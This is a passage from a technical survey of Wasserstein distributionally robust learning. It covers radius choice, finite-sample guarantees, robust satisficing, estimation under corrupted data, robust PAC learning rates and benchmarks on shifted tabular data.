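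Under some ground metrics, the sample does not converge to the source. If any two different outcomes are at distance 1, W1 is total variation, and a sample of any size from a continuous source is at distance 1 from it. If different labels are infinitely far apart, W1 is infinite unless the sample has exactly the right share of each label. When half of all patients are ill, a sample of 1,000 contains exactly 500 ill patients only about one time in 40, so a ball of finite radius around the sample usually excludes the source.

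### The first guarantee

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used these convergence results to choose a radius. They assume light tails, meaning that the expected value of exp(‖z‖ᵃ) is finite for some a > 1, which always holds for bounded data. For radii up to 1 and any dimension except 2, where the formula is slightly different, the probability that the source lies outside the ball is at most

$$c_1\exp\bigl(-c_2\,n\,\varepsilon^{\max(d,2)}\bigr).$$

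Setting this equal to a small failure probability β and solving for ε gives a radius

$$\varepsilon=\Bigl(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\Bigr)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

If the ball contains the source distribution, every model's worst-case loss over the ball is at least its expected loss under the source. So if the learner chooses the model with the smallest worst-case loss, that value is an upper bound on the model's expected loss under the source.

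ERM provides no such bound. Choosing the model with the lowest training loss favours models that did well on the sample partly by luck, so the chosen model's true loss tends to be higher than its training loss. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

In high dimensions, raising the confidence level enlarges the radius only slightly, but shrinking the radius takes far more data. With d = 10, cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% enlarges the radius by at most 9% for the same sample size, while halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

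The bound can also be valid but useless. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which all data equal 0, and the loss is 0 at that point and 1 at every positive value. Every ball of positive radius contains a distribution concentrated slightly above 0, so the worst-case loss is always 1. If the loss has no such upward jumps and grows at most linearly, the minimum worst-case loss converges to the lowest possible true loss, provided β and the radius shrink at suitable rates.

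Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their formula in practice because its constants are loose, it does not adapt to the observed data, and the bound can hold even when the source is outside the ball. They recommend cross-validation or the bootstrap instead.

### Why the ball can leave the source out

The dual form of W1 shows why a learner doesn't need the neighbourhood to contain the source. W1 is the largest difference, over all 1-Lipschitz functions, between a function's average on the sample and its average over the source. One function with a large difference is the distance to the nearest training example. It is zero at every example, but with 1,000 examples in the ten-dimensional cube, its average over the source is at least 0.415. A loss would have to dip at each of the 1,000 examples to behave like this, and no model with a few parameters has such a loss.

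For linear functions with a slope of at most 1, by contrast, the largest gap is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, which is typically about √(d/(12n)). For 1,000 examples in the same cube this is about 0.029, and quadrupling the data halves it in any dimension.

If every loss is linear and inputs are unbounded, taking the worst case over a ball of radius ε adds ε times the slope to the expected loss. A radius of about 0.03, or somewhat more for high confidence, is enough to cover the sampling error of every model at once, even though the source is at least 0.415 from the ball's centre.

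### Linear models

Linear classifiers and regressions have nonlinear losses that depend on the input only through a score ⟨w, x⟩. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) uses a theorem that reduces a ball of radius ε over all the features to a ball of radius ε‖w‖_* around the one-dimensional distribution of scores. In one dimension, the W1 distance between the empirical and true distributions falls as n^(−1/2). Requiring the bound to hold for every w at once typically multiplies it by about √d, or about 3.2 in ten dimensions.

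Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtained a radius of this order for linear models under W1, up to logarithmic factors. The worst-case loss bounds the true loss with no error term, as in the first guarantee. They assume the weights stay a minimum distance from zero.

Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend the n^(−1/2) rate to Wasserstein distances of every order. Their bounds also cover risk measures other than the expected loss, such as conditional value-at-risk. Different labels are infinitely far apart in their ground metric, so the ball usually excludes the source. Their guarantee still holds, but it requires the decision to depend on a linear score.

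### Containing the right parameters

Another approach targets the best parameters instead of a bound on the loss. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describes how Blanchet and co-authors choose the smallest radius for which the ball probably contains a distribution with the same best parameters as the source. Wang, Si and Liu use this requirement to set the radius for their learned metrics.

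Estimating a mean under squared loss shows how much this helps. The best estimate under any distribution is its mean, so the ball only has to contain one distribution with the true mean. Shifting the whole sample by the error of the sample mean produces such a distribution, and no distribution with that mean is closer to the sample. The required radius is therefore exactly the size of that error, typically 0.029 for 1,000 examples in the ten-dimensional cube.

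For general losses, Blanchet and co-authors prove that a radius proportional to n^(−1/2) is enough to give a confidence region for the best parameters when the dimension stays fixed and the sample size n goes to infinity. The result has no additive error term because it holds only in the limit, not at any particular sample size. It also does not show that the worst-case loss exceeds the true loss.

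### General losses with a small error term

Gao proves a bound for finite samples without requiring a linear score. For W1, the loss must be Lipschitz and keep its steepest average slope out to infinity, which makes the Lipschitz penalty exact. The source must have tails about as light as those of a normal distribution. In exact terms, for some constant τ, every distribution p must satisfy

$$W_1(p,\text{source})\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\text{source})}.$$

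Under this condition, the true average of a single loss with Lipschitz constant L exceeds its sample average by more than L√(τt/n) with probability at most e^(−t). The dimension does not appear in this bound because it covers only one function, not all 1-Lipschitz functions at once.

To cover a whole family of models, Gao places a grid with spacing 1/n over the parameters and applies the bound at every grid point. The bound depends on the number of grid points only through its logarithm, so the radius is about √(m/n) for m parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Models between the grid points add an error of order 1/n. A finer argument based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random noise, removes the dependence on dimension in some cases. Gao also gives versions for W2, which need smooth losses and a stronger condition on the source.

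The better rate does not always give a smaller radius. For data in the ten-dimensional cube and a model whose ten parameters lie in a set of diameter 1, the grid formula gives a radius of 0.45 with 10,000 examples and 0.054 with a million, at roughly 95% confidence. The distance from the sample to the source is at least 0.33 with 10,000 examples and at least 0.21 with a million. With 10,000 examples, the formula's radius may therefore be no smaller than the radius needed to reach the source.

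### Bounds with no error term

The error term disappears if the sampling error can be charged to the radius. Write φ_λ(z) for the supremum in the duality formula, which is the highest value of the loss minus λ times the transport cost c from z. Suppose that, for every λ that matters, the average of φ_λ over the source exceeds its average over the sample by at most λα/√n, where α is a constant. Then

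$$\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}\,\varphi_\lambda\ \ge\ \lambda\Bigl(\varepsilon-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\Bigr)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\,\varphi_\lambda.$$

Minimising both sides over λ turns the left side into the worst-case loss around the sample at radius ε, and the right side into the worst-case loss around the source at the smaller radius ε − α/√n. If the smaller radius is not negative, the right side is at least the true loss.

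The argument fails when λ is close to zero, because even a small sampling error is then large compared with λ. When the adversary can move all the data to the outcome with the highest loss, λ reaches zero. The critical radius is the smallest average distance, across models, at which this is possible. For the shop with 2 units in stock, it is 8.5, the radius at which all demand reaches 10. Beyond the critical radius, at least one model's worst-case loss is its highest possible loss, whatever the data.

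Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove a bound of this kind for W2 with the l2 norm. The radius must lie between a constant times n^(−1/2) and about half the critical radius. They assume bounded data in a convex set, twice differentiable losses, and a loss gradient that is not zero almost everywhere for any model in the family. To cover the full range of radii, they also need a condition on how each loss behaves near its maximum, which they verify for linear and logistic regression.

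Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, remove most of these restrictions. Their theorem covers W1 and any other continuous transport cost, and it allows losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks. It still requires bounded data, a positive critical radius, and a family of losses that is not too complex. A Lipschitz loss with a bounded set of parameters meets the last condition. Le and Malick doubt that a dimension-free rate extends to families without a finite set of parameters.

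For W1, the bound holds with high probability for every radius ε above α/√n, once n is large enough. The worst-case loss also exceeds the true loss by at most L(ε + α/√n) when all losses have Lipschitz constant L. With squared distance as the cost, the radius limits the square of W2, so the W2 radius itself shrinks only as n^(−1/4), more slowly than in the result by Azizian and colleagues.

The constants are large. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the confidence level is 95%, and the lower limit on λ in the proof is 1, the formula makes α at least 197, however simple the model is. As the radius grows from 0 to a quarter of the critical radius, the worst-case loss rises by at least 2 per unit of radius. It cannot rise by more than 1 in total, so the critical radius is at most 2. The theorem therefore applies only with more than about 175,000 examples. For logistic regression, the proven lower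 limit on λ shrinks exponentially as the data and weights grow, which makes α even larger. Le and Malick note that the constants could be improved.

### Quantile regression in theory and practice

Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of an outcome, such as the level that demand exceeds on only one day in ten. The newsvendor problem is a special case. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves a bound for this problem with no error term, for Wasserstein distances of every order. It needs only a finite moment of some order s above 2, and so allows much heavier tails than the earlier results. The radius is

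$$\varepsilon=C\,\frac{\bigl(\log(2n+1)\bigr)^{1/s}}{\sqrt n},$$

where C is at least 360√(d + 2) and grows for quantiles away from the median.

| Result | Order | Radius shrinks as | Main conditions | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | 1 | $n^{-1/d}$ for d > 2 | light tails | none |
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues | 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | linear models | none |
| Blanchet and co-authors | mainly 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | fixed dimension, n → ∞ | no finite-sample claim |
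| Gao | 1 and 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | Lipschitz or smooth losses, light tails | about 1/n |
| Azizian and colleagues | 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | bounded data, smooth losses | none |
| Le and Malick | 1, other costs | $n^{-1/2}$ for W1 | bounded data, continuous losses | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | all | $n^{-1/2}$ | quantile regression, moment above 2 | none |

Logarithmic factors are left out of the table.

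Zhang and colleagues also measured which radii work in practice by simulating a linear model with 30 features and standard normal noise, using W2 with the l2 norm. Training sets ranged from n = 10 to n = 10,000 examples, with 100 trials at each size and 10,000 test examples. For each size, they recorded the average radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation, the average radius with the lowest test loss, and the smallest radius at which the worst-case loss was at least the test loss in 95% of trials. All three fell roughly as n^(−1/2), or by a factor of about 32 from the smallest training set to the largest.

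The experiment supports the rate but not the constant. With 30 features and 10,000 examples, the theoretical formula gives a radius above 20, while the candidate radii ranged only from 0.001 to 2. For the median, where the formula is most favourable, a radius of 20 makes the worst-case loss at least 10, compared with a true loss of about 0.4 for the best model.

A related experiment tested whether the ball corrects sampling error. With 30 features and 50 examples, ordinary quantile regression put the intercept at 3.20, when the true 90% quantile of the noise was 6.41. Adding the penalty that corresponds to the W2 ball raised it to 4.44. The full robust method, with a radius of n^(−1/2), also shifts the intercept and put it at 7.21. This is slightly too high, but at this quantile each unit of underprediction adds nine times as much loss as a unit of overprediction. With 200 examples, the robust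 intercept of 7.73 was farther from the truth than the ordinary one of 6.00. Zhang and colleagues still report a lower test loss for the robust method than for the penalty alone.

### Choosing the radius

No formula yet gives a usable radius ε for a particular data set and model. The theorems show how ε should change with n, but their constants are either unknown or far too large. Both Azizian et al. and Le and Malick leave a practical selection procedure to future work.

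Cross-validation can choose the radius, but without a guarantee. It selects a radius that gives a low loss on held-out data, and that radius may be too small for the worst-case loss to bound the true loss. Le and Malick's bound holds when the radius is chosen from the data, but only if the radius is above α/√n, and cross-validation will rarely choose one that large. The 1/√n rate is still useful for rescaling the radius to a new sample size. If cross-validation picks 0.1 on 1,000 examples, 0.05 is a sensible starting point for 4,000 examples from the same source.

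If only a bound on the true loss is needed, a separate test set requires much less data than a Wasserstein guarantee. With losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, shows with 95% confidence that the true loss is at most about 0.012 above the test loss. This holds in any dimension and for any model trained without those examples. When the data distribution does not shift, the better reason to use a Wasserstein ball is that it may produce a better model, which has to be tested case by case.

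The formulas also assume that the examples in the sample are independent. Ten scans from each of 100 patients carry less information than one scan from each of 1,000 patients. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average distance to Markov chains and some other dependent sequences, but the robust training guarantees in the table do not cover dependent data.

None of these radii accounts for a change in the data source. Collecting more scans from an old machine shrinks the calibrated ball until it excludes the shifted distribution of readings from a new machine.

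## Learning when the shift does not go away

Protection against a lasting shift, such as a new scanner, needs a radius that stays fixed however large the sample grows.

### The worst case over a fixed ball

Lee and Raginsky (2018), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, study a ball of fixed radius ε around the true source distribution. The learner sees only a sample, so it minimises the worst-case loss around the sample instead. Lee and Raginsky compare the chosen model's worst-case loss around the source with the lowest that any model in the family achieves there. For W1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

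$$\frac{48\,\mathcal C}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\Delta}{\sqrt n}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The data must lie in a set of finite diameter Δ, and every loss must stay between 0 and M and have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The entropy integral 𝒞 measures the complexity of the family of models:

$$\mathcal C=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log N(u)}\;du.$$

Here N(u) is the smallest number of functions such that every loss in the family is within u of one of them at every possible data point. The losses must be close everywhere, not only on the source data, because an adversary can move data to points the source never produces.

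The W1 bound does not depend on the radius, so a large ball needs no more data than a small one. (For orders above 1, the second term grows as the radius shrinks.) However, the constants are large. With L, Δ and M all equal to 1, the bound requires about 270,000 examples to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if 𝒞 is zero.

Another of their theorems needs only one model whose loss grows at most in proportion to the distance from some point, rather than a Lipschitz loss for every model. Robust training can use that model as a benchmark for rejecting fragile ones. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has a loss of 0 below 1 and, say, 10 from 1 upwards. ERM always picks the second model. A W1 adversary with a radius of 0.02 can move the top fifth of the inputs up to 1, an average of 0.1 each,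 which raises that model's expected loss to 2. Robust training with enough data therefore picks the constant model. In this theorem the error term falls as the radius grows, because a stronger adversary exposes fragile models more easily.

Lee and Raginsky also bound the loss on a specific target when the learner has unlabelled data from it. They assume that an invertible transformation, such as sensor drift, changes the inputs but keeps their labels. The learner estimates the distance between the source and target inputs, adds a margin for sampling error, and uses the result as the radius ε. The chosen model's loss on the target exceeds the best possible loss by at most 2Lε plus terms that shrink as n^(−1/2).

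This bound does not show that robust training helps. Moving from the source to the target changes any model's loss by at most L times the distance between them, so the best source model's loss on the target is already within 2L times that distance of the best target model's. The margin for sampling error also reintroduces the slow n^(−1/d) rate.

### What ERM loses on a shifted target

Li and colleagues analyse the excess loss on one particular target, meaning the chosen model's expected loss there minus the lowest that any model achieves there. Write S and T for the source and target distributions, and J_S and J_T for the lowest expected loss on each. For ERM, the excess loss is at most

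$$L\,W_1(S,T)+(J_S-J_T)+\text{estimation error}.$$

The dual form of W1 implies that the model's loss on T exceeds its loss on S by at most L·W1(S, T). ERM's loss on S is within the estimation error of J_S, and subtracting J_T gives the bound. The estimation error again depends on the entropy integral and shrinks as n^(−1/2). The gap J_S − J_T does not depend on the learning method, and it is negative when the target problem is harder.

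Li and colleagues show with an example that the linear term cannot be improved. Let the loss be |1 − xz|, where the learner chooses x between 0 and 1, and let every source observation z equal 1. ERM chooses x = 1, which has zero loss on the source. If every target observation equals 2, W1 and ERM's loss are both 1, while x = 1/2 would have zero loss. If every target observation equals 3, W1 and ERM's loss are both 2, while x = 1/3 would have zero loss. The excess loss therefore grows linearly in W1 with slope L = 1.

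### A shorter distance at a price

For DRO with radius ε, the distance in the bound runs from the edge of the ball to the target. The mixtures of S and T form a straight path between them, so this distance is W1(S, T) − ε, or zero if the ball contains the target. The excess loss is at most

$$L\max\bigl(0,\,W_1(S,T)-\varepsilon\bigr)+\Lambda(\varepsilon)+(J_S-J_T)+\text{estimation error}.$$

The penalty Λ(ε) is the most that an adversary with radius ε can add to the expected loss of the best source model. A larger radius shortens the distance but raises the penalty.

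The formula explains the choice of radius but does not prove that DRO beats ERM. With unlimited data, ERM returns the best source model. Since T lies in the ball of radius W1(S, T) around S, that model's loss on the target is at most J_S + Λ(W1(S, T)). Λ rises by at most L per unit of radius, so the DRO bound is at least as high as this ERM bound at every ε. DRO may still choose a different model that does better on a given target, but whether it does depends on the problem.

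### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou proposed robust satisficing in 2023. The user sets an acceptable loss τ instead of a radius, and the learner solves

$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_p\,\ell(\theta,z)\le\tau+k\,W_1(p,q)\ \text{ for every distribution } p.$$

The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the loss can rise above τ as the data move away from the nominal distribution q. The condition applies at every distance, including zero (p = q), where it requires the training loss to be at most τ. For a linear classifier with hinge or logistic loss and unbounded inputs, the smallest possible k is the dual norm of the weights. Robust satisficing then picks the classifier with the smallest dual norm among those with a training loss of at most τ. DRO instead minimizes the training loss plus ε times the dual norm.

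Let s be the slack, the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest training loss. Li and colleagues prove that the excess loss on the target is at most

$$k\,W_1(S,T)+s+(J_S-J_T)+\text{estimation error}.$$

The fragility never exceeds L, and a larger slack can reduce it. The error term here shrinks as n^(−1/2), whereas the one in an earlier bound for robust satisficing shrank only as n^(−1/d) in high dimensions.

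In the example with loss |1 − xz|, robust satisficing with slack s below 1 gives x = 1 − s, with fragility 1 − s. DRO with any radius below 1 still gives x = 1, because lowering x raises the source loss by more than it reduces the extra loss from the worst-case shift. The table compares the target losses for a slack of 0.5 and a radius of 0.5.

| Every target observation equals | ERM and DRO, loss | DRO, bound | Satisficing, loss | Satisficing, bound |
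|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Robust satisficing does better after the large upward shifts and worse when the data stay put or move down.

### What the analyst knows about the shift

An analyst with no information about the target has no principled way to set ε or τ. Li and colleagues therefore compare the two methods when the analyst knows either the size or the direction of the shift.

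An analyst who knows only the size of the shift can use it as the DRO radius. For robust satisficing, the analyst can set τ to the ERM model's worst-case loss over the same ball. The two penalties then agree up to estimation error. The bounds favour DRO because the ball contains the target distribution, so DRO's distance term vanishes, while robust satisficing keeps a term equal to k times the size of the shift.

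If the analyst knows the direction of the shift and guesses its size, the guess defines one hypothetical target. The DRO radius is the distance to that target, and τ is the ERM model's loss on it. Robust satisficing then has the lower penalty, because DRO's penalty also accounts for the worst distribution in the ball. The shift term of robust satisficing is also lower if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true one, which is half the true distance when k is half of L. If the guess is at or above the true size, DRO has the lower shift term but robust satisficing has the lower penalty, so the bounds don't determine which method does better. If the known direction is the most damaging one, the penalties are equal, and DRO has the advantage unless the guess is far too low.

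A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower loss, so the comparison also needs experiments.

### Two inventory problems

The first test is a newsvendor problem with two products. Demand for each product is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 2. An unsold unit costs 1, and a unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. Total stock cannot exceed 105. Optimizing against a full W1 ball would give the same order as ERM, so Li and colleagues let the adversary shift only the means.

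Protecting against a shift in demand is expensive in this setup. The best plan for the source orders about 51.3 units of product 1 and 51.9 of product 2. That leaves room for fewer than 2 more units, so extra stock of product 2 soon has to replace stock of product 1. The plan costs about 5.5 on the source. If mean demand for product 2 rises by 16, the plan costs about 73, and each unit of stock switched from product 1 to product 2 saves 2 once both products are short. If mean demand for product 1 rises by 16 instead, the plan costs about 47, and each switched unit adds about 4.

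Li and colleagues tested the case where the size of the shift is known, drawing 500 random directions for each size. DRO had lower losses than robust satisficing overall, as the bounds suggest, and its advantage over ERM grew with the size of the shift, though not in every direction. Robust satisficing did worse than ERM overall.

In the test where the direction of the shift was known, its true size was 16, and the guesses of that size ranged from a third of it to four times it. The researchers drew 50 directions in which demand rose mainly for product 2 and 50 in which it rose mainly for product 1. When product 2 gained demand, both DRO and robust satisficing could beat ERM at low guesses, and robust satisficing was sometimes ahead. DRO did better at high guesses. When product 1 gained demand, DRO stayed close to ERM at low guesses, and both methods became worse than ERM at high ones, so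 knowing the direction helped little when the method protected the wrong product.

In the second problem, network lot-sizing, ten stores stock up before demand is known. Once it is known, they can ship goods to each other or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand at each store averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 7, and each store can hold 40 units. In the target, the vector of mean demands is shifted upward by a length of 4, or about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly. Li and colleagues tried prices of 5, 10 and 20 per unit for the initial stock and evaluated each plan on 1,000 simulated demands.

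When the guess was below 4, both robust methods generally cost less than ERM, and robust satisficing cost less than DRO if the guess was far too low. When the guess was above 4, the ranking depended on the price. At a price of 5, DRO stocked so much that emergency orders and shipping nearly disappeared, but the cost of the surplus made it clearly worse than ERM and robust satisficing. At a price of 20, DRO ordered less and could cost less than robust satisficing, whose orders kept growing almost in proportion to the guess. Robust satisficing usually had the lower 95th percentile of costs.

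### Training data that have already moved

So far, the training data have come from the source and the shift has come later. An adversary or a faulty instrument can also alter the training data. The damage then depends on whether the limit is on how far the data can be moved or on what share of the data can be changed.

Under the l2 norm, a point's coordinate along any fixed direction is a 1-Lipschitz function, so by the dual form an adversary with a W1 budget of ε can shift the mean by at most ε. With a total variation budget of ε, the adversary can move a share ε of the data by any distance R, which shifts the mean by εR. For example, if a clerk records one of a hundred blood pressures as 12,000 instead of 120, the total variation distance between the true and recorded data is 0.01, but the mean rises by about 119. The W1 distance is also about 119, so a W1 budget of 1 rules this error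 out.

The two kinds of damage call for different estimators. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, estimate the mean of p-dimensional data whose variances add up to at most pσ². An adversary can change the data within a W2 budget of ε. The lowest worst-case mean squared error that any estimator can achieve is

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{p\sigma^2}{n}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\Bigl(\varepsilon+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac pn}\Bigr)^2.$$

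The left expression applies if the adversary adds the same vector to every observation. The right expression applies if the adversary sees the whole sample and pushes the sample mean directly away from the true mean. With p = σ = 1, 100 observations and ε = 0.1, the values are 0.02 and 0.04. An adversary who alters each observation independently causes an error between the two.

The ordinary sample mean achieves these values exactly, whatever the budget. With unlimited data, an error of ε remains because clean data with mean θ + ε look the same as data with mean θ that an adversary has shifted by ε. Under total variation, however, the mean is a poor choice, and estimators such as the median do better. Chao and Dobriban prove a similar result for linear regression with fixed inputs, where ordinary least squares minimizes the worst-case prediction error.

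Some standard estimators fail under Wasserstein shifts. For a uniform distribution of width 1 and unknown centre, the best estimator on clean data is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations. With 100 observations and a W2 budget of 0.1, an adversary can raise the largest observation by 1, which moves the midpoint by 0.5 and makes the sample mean the better choice.

The exact formulas hold for W2 but not for W1. Under W1, the worst-case squared error of the sample mean is unbounded. Liu and Loh found optimal rates, though not exact values, for several estimation problems under W1.

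### Small moves everywhere and large moves for a few

A dataset can suffer from both a drifting sensor and a few corrupted records. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) let an adversary move a fraction η of the data anywhere and the rest by at most ρ on average. They look for an estimate of the source distribution that is close to it in W1 when both are projected onto any k-dimensional subspace. The case k = 1 covers means and linear scores, and k equal to the full dimension covers the whole distribution.

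With unlimited data, the lowest achievable error is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{k\eta}+\rho\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{k}\;\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}+\rho.$$

The rate on the left requires only that the variance in every direction is at most 1, and the rate on the right requires tails as light as those of a normal distribution. For η = 1% and k = 1, the term for the large moves is 0.1 on the left and 0.021 on the right. The small moves add ρ in both cases, because the learner cannot tell whether the data drifted by ρ or came from a different source.

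If all the corruption is local, no estimate improves on the corrupted sample in the limit of unlimited data. Standard methods handle purely global corruption by deleting outlying points until the variance looks normal. Handling both together is harder because local moves can also raise the variance. But if we discard the share η of the data with the longest moves, no remaining move is longer than ρ/η, so the average squared move is at most ρ²/η. The algorithm by Nietert and colleagues adds up the excess variance over all directions where the variance is too high. If the total is above roughly η + ρ²/η, it randomly deletes points that lie far out in those directions and repeats; otherwise it stops.

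For sources with bounded variance, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with probability at least 2/3, achieves the rate on the left plus a sampling error of about k√d·n^(−1/max(k, 2)). The sample size n must be at least on the order of d·log(d)/η.

The cleaned estimate can also serve as the centre of a Wasserstein ball. If every loss depends on the data only through k linear features, the radius only has to match the estimate's error in k dimensions, even if the ball excludes the source. The resulting model's excess loss on the clean source is at most a constant times the product of this radius and the Lipschitz constant of the best loss. This guarantee covers corrupted training data, but not a later shift.

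*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* addresses training outliers and distribution shift together but models them separately. An adversary first replaces a share η of the training data, and the test data then shift within a W1 ball around the clean source. Enlarging the ball to cover the outliers would instead prepare the model for future data that also contain them.

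For convex Lipschitz losses of a linear score, the method replaces the W1 worst case with the usual norm penalty. The data then affect the weight updates only through weighted averages of the inputs, which the method computes with an outlier-robust estimator. With about d/η examples, up to logarithmic factors, it comes within a constant times √η of the lowest worst-case loss around the clean source. The constant grows with the size of the best weights and the spread of the data. The method reduces to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers and to ordinary outlier-robust learning when the radius is zero.

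### How many examples a per-input attack costs

For attacks with a separate limit on each input, a sharp result appeared in September 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, count the examples that a learner needs for a robust error at most γ above the lowest in a given class of classifiers. An input counts as an error if any permitted change to it causes a wrong prediction. Let v be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of the order of

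$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

is enough. The smaller number applies when some classifier in the class has no robust error, and the larger one applies in general. These are the same rates as for learning without an attacker, whatever changes the attacker may make. Bounds from 2019 could be exponentially larger in v. Omar Montasser independently proved the same rate for the case with no robust error.

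Standard adversarial training does not achieve this. For some classes, even of VC dimension 1, there are attacks under which every learner that must output a member of the class fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep each example with probability one half, choose the classifier with the lowest robust error on the remaining examples, and take a majority vote of the classifiers from all such subsets. Voting over a random selection of subsets also works.

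Their proof for the case with no robust error removes one example at a time and checks whether the vote of classifiers trained on subsets of the rest fails on it. When the vote fails, at least half of those classifiers are wrong on one particular altered version of the example, while every classifier trained with the example is right on it. A classifier that is wrong on many of these altered examples must therefore come from a subset that omits all of the originals, and few subsets do. A class with a small VC dimension also has few distinct patterns of errors. Together these facts limit the number of failures to 60v, so with v = 10 and 60,000 examples the expected robust error is at most about 1%.

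Robustness to a limited change on each input partly carries over to an average budget. A W1 adversary with radius ε can move at most a share ε/ρ of the data farther than ρ. A classifier with a robust error of R against changes of up to ρ on each input therefore has a worst-case error of at most R + ε/ρ over the W1 ball. With R = 5%, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 10%.

The optimality does not carry over to W1 neighbourhoods, because the learner competes with the classifier that does best against per-input attacks, and that classifier can do poorly when the adversary has one budget shared across all inputs. The proof also relies on classifiers that resist every permitted change to their training examples. Under W1, any classifier that separates two classes has a positive worst-case error at every positive radius, since the adversary can always move a small share of the data across the boundary.

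Lee and Raginsky's bound does not fill this gap. If two classifiers disagree at even one point, their 0-1 losses differ by 1 there, so any infinite class of classifiers has an infinite entropy integral. The theory therefore needs a smoother loss, and a low value of such a loss does not guarantee a low robust error.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

More data cannot always remove the conflict between performance on the source and performance in the worst case. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, assume unlimited data and find the models for which neither loss can fall without raising the other. For linear regression with squared loss and a W2 ball, they minimise

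$$\lambda R(w)+\bigl(\sqrt{R(w)}+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2\bigr)^2,$$

where R(w) is the mean squared error on the source and the second term is the worst-case error. Varying λ traces out the trade-off.

Suppose the outcome equals a single feature plus noise, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The radius is 0.5, and the learner knows the source exactly. The most accurate model on the source has a weight of 1, an ordinary error of 1 and a worst-case error of 2.25. The most robust model has a weight of 0.42, which lowers the worst-case error to 1.87 but raises the ordinary error to 1.33. More data would not remove this extra error of 0.33, because the learner already knows the source.

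For linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes, Mehrabi and colleagues report that the trade-off between ordinary and worst-case error disappears when the ground metric is the l2 norm. The reason is easiest to see when all features are independent and equally noisy. The distances from the data to a decision boundary halfway between the classes have the same spread for every orientation of the boundary, so the orientation that puts the class means farthest from the boundary minimizes both errors. This argument fails if some features are noisier than others. It also fails for the l∞ norm, as in the earlier example with 100 weak features.

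## What tests on shifted data show

Most shifts are not constructed to fit a Wasserstein ball. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (a methodological commentary) describes a large US e-commerce company that used a model to predict which customers would leave. The model became much less accurate for customers who joined after a marketing campaign. Tests on shifts like this can show whether robust training helps when the ball is only a guess at how the data will change.

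### The tabular benchmark

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 86,000 models on five tabular data sets. Three use US census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has recently changed address or has public health insurance. The other two predict whether a road accident was severe and whether a taxi ride took more than 30 minutes. Most of the shifts are between states, cities or years. The researchers also created one by sampling mostly younger people for the source data and mostly older people for the target data.

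A 2023 benchmark compared 22 methods, including ERM with linear models and neural networks, ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost, and five forms of DRO. All five DRO methods reweight the training data, either by example or by group, so the benchmark did not test a Wasserstein ball.

To find out why accuracy fell, Liu and colleagues separated changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Let S be the source, T the target, and r_S(x) and r_T(x) a model's error rate on input x in each. The method uses a shared input distribution M, with density proportional to p_S p_T/(p_S + p_T), which is high only where both densities are high. The rise in error is then

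$$\bigl(\mathbb E_M r_S-\mathbb E_S r_S\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb E_M r_T-\mathbb E_M r_S\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb E_T r_T-\mathbb E_M r_T\bigr).$$

The middle bracket holds the inputs fixed and changes only the relation. The other two change only the inputs.

Suppose 80% of the source and 20% of the target are young, so M is half young and half old. The model's error rate is 10% for young people in both places, but for old people it is 20% in the source and 30% in the target. The overall error rate rises from 12% to 26%. Moving from S to M adds 3 percentage points, the changed relation adds 5, and moving from M to T adds 6.

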